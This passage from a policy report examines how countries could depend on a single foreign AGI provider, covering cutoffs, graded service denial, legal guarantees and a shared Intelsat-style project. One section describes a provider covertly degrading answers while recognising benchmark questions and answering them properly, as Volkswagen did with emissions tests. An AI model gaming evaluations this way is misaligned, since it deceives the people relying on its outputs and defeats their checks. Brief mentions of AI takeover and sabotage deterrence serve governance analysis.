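The main argument for Secretary of State Rubio's view that rival AI systems waste resources is scale. Froman compares Europe's plan to invest about $47 billion in AI infrastructure with the $650 billion or more that American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. He thinks the advantages of local models, such as better knowledge of local languages, can't make up for the difference in size. Brookings (2026) adds that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on, and that some sovereignty goals may backfire.

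Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, replies that countries renting their AI must accept the owner's terms, including the loss of access. CNAS (2026) likewise attributes much of the interest in sovereign AI to fear that Washington will restrict access or use dependence as leverage. The think tank wants America to sell more AI abroad, but argues that no country, even a close ally, will accept complete dependence on American technology. Some governments were planning for restrictions before June. A Singaporean minister told parliament in May that the country should not assume it would always get early access to frontier models.

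Rubio's argument is strong against a small country trying to train a frontier model, but much weaker against a modest fallback. Suppose a year without foreign AI would cost Southland $1.2 billion, and a domestic system running an open-weight model would reduce that loss to $400 million. If the system costs $60 million a year, it is worth buying as insurance when the yearly chance of such a cutoff is above 7.5 percent.

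The system could also pay for itself even if no cutoff ever came, by reducing the concessions Westland could extract. If refusing a demand brings a 50 percent chance of a cutoff, Westland can extract concessions worth up to $600 million from Southland without the fallback, but only $200 million with it. These benefits depend on the open model being a reasonable substitute. If closed models became so much better that the fallback reduced the loss only to $1.1 billion, the chance of a cutoff would have to exceed 60 percent for the same $60 million to be worth spending as insurance.

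## How would dependence on a single AGI provider differ from earlier dependence?

Southland's $60 million fallback is worth buying only while an open-weight model can do most of what Westland's AI does. If Westland had the only AGI, an open-weight model probably couldn't. Southland would then rely on one foreign service for much of its economy and government, whereas SWIFT, GPS and Android each did one kind of job. It might also have few people left who could do the work themselves if the service were cut off. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so no provider has such a monopoly, and most writing on this subject is forecast or conjecture.

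### What a monopoly would require

A provider could be the sole source of AGI only if four conditions held at once: its lead lasted long enough for others to become dependent, its weights stayed secret, no open-weight model was good enough for the same work, and nobody else had enough computers to run a comparable system at scale.

A shortage of chips could preserve the monopoly even if the weights leaked. Suppose Southland's spies steal a copy of Westland's AGI. Replacing the service takes 50,000 chips, but Southland has only 2,000, enough to replace 4 percent of the service. That might keep the hospitals and the central bank running, but not much else.

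Selling access to an AGI makes the provider's lead harder to keep. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative post from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that customers can train their own models on the answers they buy. A provider that wants other countries to depend on its AGI therefore has to sell them answers they can use to copy it. A commenter on the LessWrong version expects leaks and spying to decline once AIs do the research, because no human would know the important secrets. But customers could still train models on the answers they buy.

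The monopolist would also have to outpace either the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries.

### Would the lead last?

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one keeps the same proportional lead. Forethought argues that AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output. In a simple version of the argument, a country's output after t years is

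Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. With k = 0.01, a country that starts at 2 reaches 4 after 25 years, while one that starts at 1 reaches only 1.33. The larger economy was twice the size of the smaller one and is now three times the size. After 40 years it is six times the size. (The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can't hold for ever.)

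The equation ignores trade. If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AGI could raise that to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's gains in the industrial revolution, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. It concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only by making a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

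In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a contest between a leader and a follower. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. The model tracks the gaps between the two in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

Even without AI that improves itself, the lead can grow if use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

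β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is the strength of the effect of quality on use, and λₓ and λ_z are the yearly rates at which the quality and usage gaps would shrink on their own. If both gaps shrink by 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.02 and the lead fades. With β = 0.3, it is 0.06 and the lead grows.

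Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the two converged again. These figures are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on one assumption. Sytsma draws the quality gap's yearly growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assume AI that widens its own lead. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps, and only about 5 percent of the others ended with one. The model therefore shows what would follow if AI could improve itself quickly, but offers little evidence that it will.

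Other countries might also catch up by working together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computers and train frontier models within a few years. It adds that they would probably have to invest much more to keep up as the frontier moved. If they caught up once, Southland would have a second supplier, but perhaps only for a while.

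RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduces eight scenarios for AGI and world power. In one, "The New '90s", centralised AGI development strengthens the United States while other countries trail. RAND calls the effects it examined "perhaps unlikely but significant", and the same is true of an AGI monopoly.

### Who would hold the switch?

A company mostly wants money, and a monopolist can get it by raising prices, without threatening anyone. Forethought gives the example of German workers who build robots in German factories by following instructions from American AI. If several American companies sell this service, competition leaves much of the gain with the Germans, but a single seller can keep most of it.

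The owner of a company may have political aims as well, as Ukraine found when its army depended on Musk's decisions about Starlink. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, warns that a privately built AGI might answer only to the chief executive. But the note considers a company less likely than a government to dominate the world, because the company's own government can watch it and take control of it by force. Southland would therefore have to worry about both the company and Westland's government, which could overrule the company, as Washington overruled Anthropic in June 2026.

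If Westland's government ran the AGI itself, there would be no company to resist a cutoff or lobby against it to protect foreign sales. The government could also ask for concessions that a company would have no use for, such as a military base or a vote at the United Nations.

Several governments could instead run the AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project with half its data centres in the United States and the rest in other member countries. The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and their leaders would all have access to kill switches in the data centres. The United States would still largely control the project.

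Shared control of an AGI project could make a cutoff harder or easier. Requiring all members to agree would slow a cutoff, as it has slowed the EU's SWIFT bans. But if each founding government could use the kill switches alone, any one of them could stop the service for everyone, including itself.

Countries outside a joint AGI project might be worse off than if its members competed. When Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in 2025, France said it was still sharing its own. If France and the United States ran a single AGI project, Ukraine might have no other ally to ask for access. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists less access for the rest of the world as one effect of merging Western projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that a joint project would make a monopoly more likely than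 regulated private companies would.

### SWIFT, GPS, Android and AGI compared

The last column of this table is a forecast, and assumes that one provider has met all four conditions for a monopoly.

| | SWIFT | GPS | Google's Android services | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions affected | Payments abroad | Navigation and timing | Phone apps | Most work done on a computer, and perhaps much physical work |
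| Substitutes | Smaller networks that few foreign banks use | Three other global systems | Other app stores, weak outside China | None good enough |
| Could people take over? | Yes, slowly and with more errors | Partly, with maps | Users can switch phones | Less and less as skills disappear |
| Does the gap widen while a state builds its own? | Slowly | Hardly | Yes, as developers leave | Perhaps quickly |
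| Can users stockpile it? | No | No | Existing phones keep working | Only past output, such as finished software |
| Graded denial | Some banks, not others | A less accurate signal, easy to measure | Missing apps and updates, easy to see | Slower, older or slightly worse answers |
| Effect on defence | Indirect, through money | Direct, but other signals exist | Small | Direct, in planning, cyber defence and weapons design |
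| What the provider sees | Payments | Nothing | Much about individual users | Plans and the reasoning behind them |
| Provider's need for customers | High, because members own it | None | High | High at first, perhaps low later |

The breadth of AGI matters partly because one service is often the fallback for another. A bank that loses SWIFT can telephone its instructions, and a ship that loses GPS can use its radar. If AGI runs the bank's telephone service and interprets the ship's radar, a cutoff takes away the fallback along with the service. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes how industrial countries agreed to hold emergency oil reserves after the 1973 crisis, but countries cannot stockpile the AI answers they will need next month.

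After a cutoff, a dependent state could keep whatever the AGI had already produced. Software would still run, factories could still make a drug the AGI had designed, and engineers could still read its manuals, but these would lose value as conditions changed and faults appeared. A state could also stockpile chips beforehand in the hope of running a rival system later, but Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI chips depreciate quickly.

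Whether a widening gap matters depends on the task. Suppose AGI becomes twice as useful every year, and Southland takes three years to build a system as good as today's. When Southland finishes, its system will be one-eighth as useful as Westland's. The weaker system may be fine for translating tax forms, because the required standard hardly changes, just as drivers don't need GPS to be more accurate than five metres. Relying on it would be dangerous in cyber defence, where Southland has to match attackers who have the newer system.

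An AGI provider might also need its customers less than earlier providers did. Today's AI companies depend on foreign sales to help pay for their computers. A company with AGI could use it to design drugs or run factories, and sell the results. Computers are scarce, so cutting off Southland would also free some for another customer. If Southland pays $60 million a year and another customer will pay $55 million for the same capacity, the cutoff costs the provider only $5 million a year. That makes the threat much more credible than it was when Westland's payments company had to give up the whole $60 million.

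### Could people take the work back?

In the earlier example, Northland needed only three months to revive its old payment system, but it needed engineers who understood that system. After ten years of relying on AGI, it might not have them. Suppose a tax office with 1,000 assessors stops hiring when AGI takes over their work, and 10 percent of the remaining assessors leave each year. After seven years 478 are left, and after fifteen years 206. If a cutoff comes then, the office can recruit again, but the 206 have to train the newcomers while dealing with urgent cases.

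The amount of work may also have grown. If AGI made checking a tax return almost free, the office might check ten times as many returns, and even its original staff could not keep up after a cutoff.

Skills can fade among people who stay in their jobs. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

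With most of today's AI tools, people still do the job. Marciniak cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with help from AI. Taking the tool away would reduce their output by about 13 percent. If AGI replaced the agents, a cutoff would initially stop all output.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and that this incentive will weaken as AI replaces people. They are mainly concerned that humanity as a whole will lose influence, but their argument also applies to one country's dependence on another. If most of Southland's tax revenue came from companies that ran on Westland's AGI, Southland's government would have a reason to please Westland even without a threat.

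### Worse service instead of no service

Westland could also pressure Southland without stopping the service. It could put Southland's requests at the back of the queue, withhold certain tools, or supply each new version a year late. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will offer different countries different versions of American AI. It compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself. But the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does, whereas a fighter jet changes little after delivery.

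Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to attach conditions to access, such as limits on cooperation with Chinese technology companies. Graded denial suits this bargaining because Westland can withdraw access gradually and restore it when Southland complies. Each step also harms Westland less than a full cutoff would, so Southland is more likely to believe the threat.

Southland would notice a slow service or an old version, but it would have much more trouble noticing slightly worse answers. A receiver at a surveyed point could reveal the errors in GPS, and the equivalent for AGI is a set of questions with known answers. Suppose the AGI normally gets 90 percent of them right. With 100 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 3 points, so Southland would probably miss a real 3-point fall. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by only about 1 point, so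 that fall would be fairly easy to spot.

But Southland needs AGI most for questions it can't answer itself, and it can't use those questions as tests. The provider might also recognise the test questions and answer them properly, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a state can keep formal authority over AI in its hospitals and police while lacking the technical ability to check it.

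Even a provider can miss a decline in the quality of its own model. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude worse. The company said its own tests had not detected the problems users were reporting.

A model's quality can also fall only on certain subjects. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was intentional, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Since DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, the case also shows that running a model on a country's own computers doesn't guarantee sound answers.

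Secretly giving Southland worse answers would be useless as a threat, because Southland can't give in to pressure it doesn't know about. It would be more useful for weakening Southland's industry or army. No public evidence shows that a government has ordered an AI provider to do this. The possibility could still hurt honest providers, since a suspicious customer would have no easy way to check.

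### Defence after a cutoff

A provider could cut off an army that relied on its AGI at a time of the provider's choosing, such as the first hour of a war. Ukraine's sea drones lost their connection near Crimea in 2022, but its officers could still plan the next attack. If AGI had been planning the attacks, repairing the drones' software and defending the army's networks, a cutoff would have disrupted all three at once. If Westland itself were the enemy, it would keep its AGI while Southland lost access.

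This could also weaken Southland's ability to deter a cutoff. In the earlier example, Southland could prevent one by threatening to withhold a metal that Westland needed. That threat would still be credible, because a few officials can stop shipments at a port without AI. But a threat to retaliate with cyberattacks would be less credible if Southland needed Westland's AGI to carry them out.

### From 90 to 99 percent

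Clayton and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much Southland could lose. Suppose Southland spends $100 billion a year and buys all its AI abroad. Westland supplies a share ω of that AI, and AI accounts for a share s of Southland's total spending. If these spending shares would otherwise stay fixed, losing Westland's AI reduces what Southland's money can buy by

L = $100 billion × (1 − (1 − ω)^(s/(σ − 1)))

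where σ measures how easily Southland can replace one supplier with another. The table uses σ = 6 for good substitutes and σ = 2 for poor ones. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured σ for AGI.

| Westland's share of Southland's AI | Substitutes | Loss if AI is 2% of spending | Loss if AI is 30% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Good | $0.9 billion | $12.9 billion |
| 99% | Good | $1.8 billion | $24.1 billion |
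| 90% | Poor | $4.5 billion | $49.9 billion |
| 99% | Poor | $8.8 billion | $74.9 billion |

If refusing a demand brings a 50 percent chance of a year-long cutoff, Southland should concede up to half of these amounts, or about $0.5 billion to $37 billion.

The last few percent of control matter, as they did for finance, and going from 90 to 99 percent roughly doubles most of the losses. But AI's share of spending matters more. Raising it from 2 to 30 percent multiplies the losses by 8 to 14. A 30 percent share is plausible if AGI can do any human job, as Sytsma's model assumes, because pay for work makes up 70 percent of income.

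Slow adoption would therefore protect dependent states for some time, even from a monopolist. Sytsma bases his assumptions about how AGI would spread partly on smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10 to 50 percent of people. Hospitals, courts and power companies might take much longer, because they would have to change their rules, equipment and staff. A country that adopts AGI slowly to stay safe would also give up some of its benefits, so it could fall behind its neighbours.

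As with finance, the formula assumes that other suppliers can expand, which is even less likely for AGI. If they had 1 percent of the market, their sales to Southland would have to rise a hundredfold, which is impossible if they lack the chips. The formula also treats σ as fixed, though substitutes would get worse as people lost their skills and Westland's AGI improved. It leaves out any damage to Southland's defences. At a share of exactly 100 percent, it implies that Southland loses everything, because it doesn't account for people going back to doing the work themselves.

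It also says nothing about what Southland could do to Westland in return, which could make Westland's threats less believable.

### What dependent states could do in return

An AGI provider would itself depend on other countries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists ASML's machines for printing advanced chips, TSMC's factories, and high-bandwidth memory from a few Korean and American companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, adds mineral refining. If the AGI were American, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and China would all have something to bargain with.

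Their threats would work more slowly than the provider's, though. A customer that is cut off loses AGI within hours, while a provider that loses its supply of new chips can keep using the ones it has, as a country under a chip embargo can. If the Netherlands and an American AGI provider cut each other off on the same day, the Dutch would probably feel it first. The Dutch threat would be stronger if the provider needed to expand quickly to stay ahead of a rival. It might also weaken with time because, according to the Chicago Policy Review, Washington has more reason to copy a foreign supplier the more it depends on that supplier.

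Most countries don't have a company like ASML, but they could refuse to buy other goods from the provider's country, or offer their data centres and electricity to a competitor. Some might try to steal the model's weights. Forethought suggests that other countries could try to get the weights by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts, and that countries left out of an AGI project might even attack it. A joint project would be harder to threaten, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer powerful opponents.

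Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect major powers to sabotage a rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They argue that this deterrent already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

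Sabotage makes more sense for a rival than for a dependent customer. China might gain by disabling an American data centre, but if Southland destroyed the computers that ran its own hospitals, it would be cutting itself off. It would also be hard to tell how close a project was to AGI, and a state that waited for proof might wait too long. In Sytsma's simulations, opponents stepped in once the leader's income was five times theirs, with measures such as tight controls on chips. The strongest version of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where the leader's AI did not improve itself, but in only 12 percent of cases where it did.

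Sytsma also finds that acting early works better than acting late. But a government that acts early has to rely on forecasts and could start a conflict over a monopoly that would never have come about. Forethought argues that an AGI project should therefore give other countries large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

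## Can law or institutions guarantee access against political cutoffs?

A government's promise to keep supplying AGI is credible only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Political scientists call the difficulty of making such a promise credible a commitment problem. Westland had this problem in the payments example, when it promised to take only $20 million a year from each of ten countries but could take $70 million once their own systems had declined.

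Westland earns $200 million a year if it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise and the ten countries can leave within a year, it collects $700 million and then nothing, which equals three and a half years of earnings from keeping its word. If they need three years to leave, it collects $2.1 billion, or ten and a half years of those earnings. A government that plans four years ahead would keep the promise in the first case and break it in the second.

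Fear of losing customers deters a cutoff only if customers can leave quickly, and the customers of a sole AGI provider couldn't. A guarantee would have to add another deterrent, such as a legal penalty, or prevent Westland from deciding on a cutoff alone.

### Security exceptions at the WTO

The World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) limits discrimination in services trade. It mainly protects companies that want to sell services abroad, so it offers little to a foreign customer whose service has been cut off. Article XIV bis also lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

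The United States has long argued that this wording leaves the decision entirely to the government that invokes it. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel, which was interpreting the almost identical exception for goods, held that judges could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure had a plausible connection to security. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine clearly counted as an emergency.

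By that standard, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would be hard to defend if a jailbreak was the only reason for it. But a country that won such a case might gain little. The Russian case took more than two years, and WTO rulings don't normally compensate for past losses. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked judges since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses can therefore leave the ruling unresolved by appealing, as the United States did in 2023 after panels rejected its security defence of steel tariffs.

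### Contracts, blocking laws and retaliation

Southland could sue the provider instead, but commercial contracts usually excuse a company whose government forbids it to deliver, and they often cap damages at about a year's fees. Southland pays Westland's company $60 million a year and would lose $1.2 billion in a year without the service, so even a successful claim might recover only 5 percent of the loss.

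The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including those on Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cut off the phone and internet lines of an Iranian bank in Hamburg that paid it about €2,000 a month. Telekom's parent company earned roughly half its revenue in the United States. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that such a cutoff could break the statute even if no American official had ordered it. But it told the German court to consider whether continuing the service would cause Telekom disproportionate losses, so a company with more to lose in America has a stronger excuse for obeying American law. The statute also didn't keep Iranian banks on SWIFT, and it doesn't bind American AI companies.

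Since December 2023 the EU has also had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it respond to a country's economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to European markets. Unlike with sanctions, one or two member states can't veto its use. But it applies only when a foreign government is trying to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The June order came with no known demand, so it probably wouldn't have qualified.

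### Buying from providers that a foreign state can't stop

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) proposed four levels of protection for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The expected shares of government data come from Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, except the last share, which is what remains after the others are subtracted.

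| Level | Protection against a foreign cutoff | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and equipment stay in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | A foreign-owned provider must show that its home state can't disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the country concerned | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software | 1% |

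An American-owned provider would struggle to prove what level 2 requires. The Atlantic Council points out that US export controls generally attach to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. A European subsidiary can't stop the US government from ordering its parent company to withhold updates. Level 2 would also require providers to block remote features in foreign software that could disrupt the service, and to have a plan for replacing that software if a foreign government restricted it. None of the levels covers hardware, so a level 4 cloud could still depend on American chips.

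To be recognised at level 3, a country must be unable to compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026). It also needs an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The United States would have trouble meeting the first condition unless the Commission read it leniently.

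The Act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament updated its briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The two members leading Parliament's work on it had published a draft report a week earlier, but Parliament had not settled its position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The two members warned that the Commission's version could allow "sovereignty washing", in which providers get a sovereign label without offering real independence. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, also expects the proposal to preserve the status quo, which is plausible if 70 percent of government data stays at level 1.

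Stronger protection would cost more. The Commission's upper estimate for its proposal is €18 billion over ten years, while a study reported in ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* puts the cost at €115 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the study, and much of the €115 billion depends on the EU extending the rules to private companies.

### Six years' notice for GPS

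The United States has made a more specific promise about GPS. In 1994 it offered the civilian signal free to the world's airlines through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and it renewed the offer in a letter of 10 September 2007, which appears in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The head of the US aviation authority wrote in the letter that the government "expects to provide at least six years' notice" before ending the service. She made this conditional on funding from Congress.

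The United States has promised at least six years' notice before ending civilian GPS service. That is too short to build a navigation system, since India needed twelve years to get from approval to regional service. Six years is long enough to replace receivers with ones that use Galileo or BeiDou, so the notice became more valuable once other countries had built these alternatives. The promise sets no penalty for breaking it and doesn't rule out jamming in a war zone. Washington has probably kept it because ending the service would also hurt American airlines.

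The 2004 agreement to separate the GPS and Galileo signals has a firmer basis, because each side still wants to be able to jam the other's signals without losing its own. Each also has its own satellites, so neither has to trust the other to keep a service running.

Advance notice would also help with AI cutoffs. If Southland had a year's warning, it could install its $60 million fallback before the cutoff and lose $400 million in the first year instead of $1.2 billion. But Westland could break a promise to give notice as easily as a promise to maintain access.

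### Microsoft's pledge and Washington's assurances

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. The promise is fairly believable, because a lawsuit would cost Microsoft much less than losing European customers. But it offers limited protection, because Microsoft would normally have to obey the order during the case unless a judge suspended it. The June order on Anthropic's models, for example, ended before any court had ruled on it. The promise also doesn't clearly cover a single customer under sanctions, such as the prosecutor who lost his email.

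Microsoft also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something and releases it under agreed conditions. It may be more useful than the promise to sue, because the partners could keep existing services running, at least until they needed new security updates.

Governments have received vaguer assurances. S. Krishnan, the top official in India's IT ministry, met American officials on 24 June 2026 during a summit of the Pax Silica alliance. According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, he said they had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", but added that India would have to see what happened in practice. Fable 5 was still offline everywhere at the time.

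That article and Seth's *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (2026) both attribute the assurance to the Indian side. Jacob Helberg, the American official who met Krishnan, said publicly only that Washington would continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing the models. When the controls ended a week later, the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios report. In the same report, an Emirati official asked Washington to include trusted partners in decisions about controls instead of imposing the results on them.

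The EU joined Pax Silica without even an informal guarantee of access. The G7 has discussed "trusted partners" but has not published a guarantee. Just Security notes that formal agreements guaranteeing access to AI "do not yet exist".

Membership of Pax Silica could weaken the assurances. In August 2026 Reuters saw an undated draft letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. The draft warned them against joining initiatives with conflicting requirements. An American official said this referred to China's rival AI organisation. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. A country that gave up Chinese suppliers to comply would take longer to replace American ones after a cutoff, so Washington would lose less by breaking its word.

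### Intelsat, a shared provider

Dependent states could instead ask for a share in running the service. One precedent is Intelsat, which the United States founded with its allies in 1964 and which operated a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory.

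Members' votes depended on how much they used the system, so a country's influence grew with its dependence. The United States began with 60.1 percent. Important decisions required its votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some decisions, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the United States could eventually get some decisions through without any European support, but never without other members. The permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 percent from 1973.

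That agreement, published by the United Nations (1981), begins from the principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. According to the text on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency, the board could still suspend a member that broke the rules, after considering its defence, but expulsion needed the approval of a second body, the Meeting of Signatories.

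Intelsat's protections depended on its members' interests. When the Cold War ended and competitors appeared, rich countries lost interest in the shared system, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. In 2012 it stopped carrying Iranian state television under pressure from American sanctions.

Forethought has also published a rough draft of a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and eight other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. A country would lose its good standing, and with it all trade in AI, if it trained a very large model without permission or took "aggressive action" against a member. The draft contains no notice period or appeal.

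Removing a country's good standing would take two-thirds of the votes. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could exclude a country without any other member's vote. If every share carried a vote, it would need the support of all eight other founders or some votes from outside the group. Forethought's summary describes a further requirement, the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders, that would prevent the United States from acting alone, but the voting clause in the draft treaty omits it.

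### Stopping a dangerous system without handing out a weapon

A joint project needs a way to shut down an AGI that is behaving dangerously or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Whoever can shut it down can also threaten to do so for political reasons. Making the shutdown harder reduces the risk of coercion but may leave a dangerous system running.

Suppose nine founders decide independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of recognising a real danger in time and a 10 percent chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown for political reasons. The table shows how the number of founders needed to stop the system affects the risk of failing to act on a real danger and the risk of a political shutdown.

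| Founders needed | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a political shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 61% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, requiring three founders looks like a reasonable compromise. But allies often share intelligence and political aims, so they might all miss the same danger or join the same pressure campaign. If they always acted together, requiring more of them would make no difference.

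Copies of the weights create a similar conflict. If each founder held a complete copy, no single government could take the model away from the rest. But if each copy had a 10 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 61 percent. A stolen copy could be impossible to recall, and whoever held it could remove the safeguards.

Founders can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and splitting the key. In a simple version, the key is the number 7. The founders draw the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give each of three members one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line and find the key, but one member alone can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. With more complicated curves, the founders can require more members to combine their points.

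Forethought suggests requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. If each founder has a 10 percent chance of having its part of the key stolen, the chance that thieves collect six parts is less than 0.01 percent. But any four founders could block decryption by refusing to help. If each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least four refuse is about 0.8 percent.

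Splitting the key works best while the model is in storage, because a running model needs decrypted weights. A government with access to the computers might copy those weights or switch off the power. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* doubted that any multinational project could stop its technology from spreading.

### A suspension rule for a joint AGI project

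A treaty can make coercion harder by separating the decision to stop a dangerous model from the decision to cut off a country that misuses it. The founders should stop a dangerous model for everyone, but follow a slower procedure with more safeguards before cutting off one country. The rule below is one possible design.

| | Safety stop | Suspension of one country |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any three founders | Any three founders, with written evidence |
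| Who loses access | Everyone, including the founders | The country concerned |
| Permitted reason | Evidence that the model is dangerous | Misuse listed in the treaty, such as a cyberattack |
| Notice | None | 30 days, though the project can block the misused function at once |
| Vote | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders, within 72 hours | The same, with the accused country unable to vote |
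| Appeal | Outside experts review the evidence within two weeks | Independent judges decide before the suspension begins |
| Expiry | After 30 days unless a new vote renews it | After 90 days unless a new vote renews it |

Suppose Westland, one of the founders, wants to suspend Southland for buying a rival's radar. The treaty doesn't list that as misuse, so the judges should reject the suspension even if Westland wins the vote. Westland could claim that the model is dangerous and ask for a safety stop, but a stop would cut off Westland too. If it costs Southland $100 million a month and Westland's larger economy $1 billion, Westland would lose ten times as much as Southland. The June order had a similar effect by accident, because it also cut off Americans.

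Automatic expiry of suspensions matters because the founders might otherwise need a two-thirds vote to restore access. A founder with 52 percent of the vote could then single-handedly keep a country suspended for years.

These safeguards have drawbacks. If the 72 hours pass without enough votes, the model goes back into service even if it is dangerous. The treaty could keep it off until the experts report, but that would let three founders interrupt everyone's service for two weeks. Thirty days' notice gives a country time to misuse functions that the project hasn't blocked. The accused country also needs to see the evidence, which may reveal how an intelligence service obtained it.

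### Would the strongest founder obey?

Westland could ignore the treaty and order the data centres on its territory to stop serving Southland. Data centres in the other founding countries might keep serving Southland, but they would be short of capacity if they also had to serve everyone else Westland had dropped.

Other founders could discourage Westland from breaking the treaty by threatening to withhold something it needs, such as maintenance for chipmaking machines. Just Security argues that a country is safest when it is the best in the world at some part of the AI supply chain. It also recommends agreements modelled on the International Energy Agency, whose members promise to act together when oil supplies fail. Most countries have little to withhold on their own, so the Atlantic Council urges African governments to negotiate as a bloc. But a group threat works only if the members are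 willing to lose their own service for the sake of one country.

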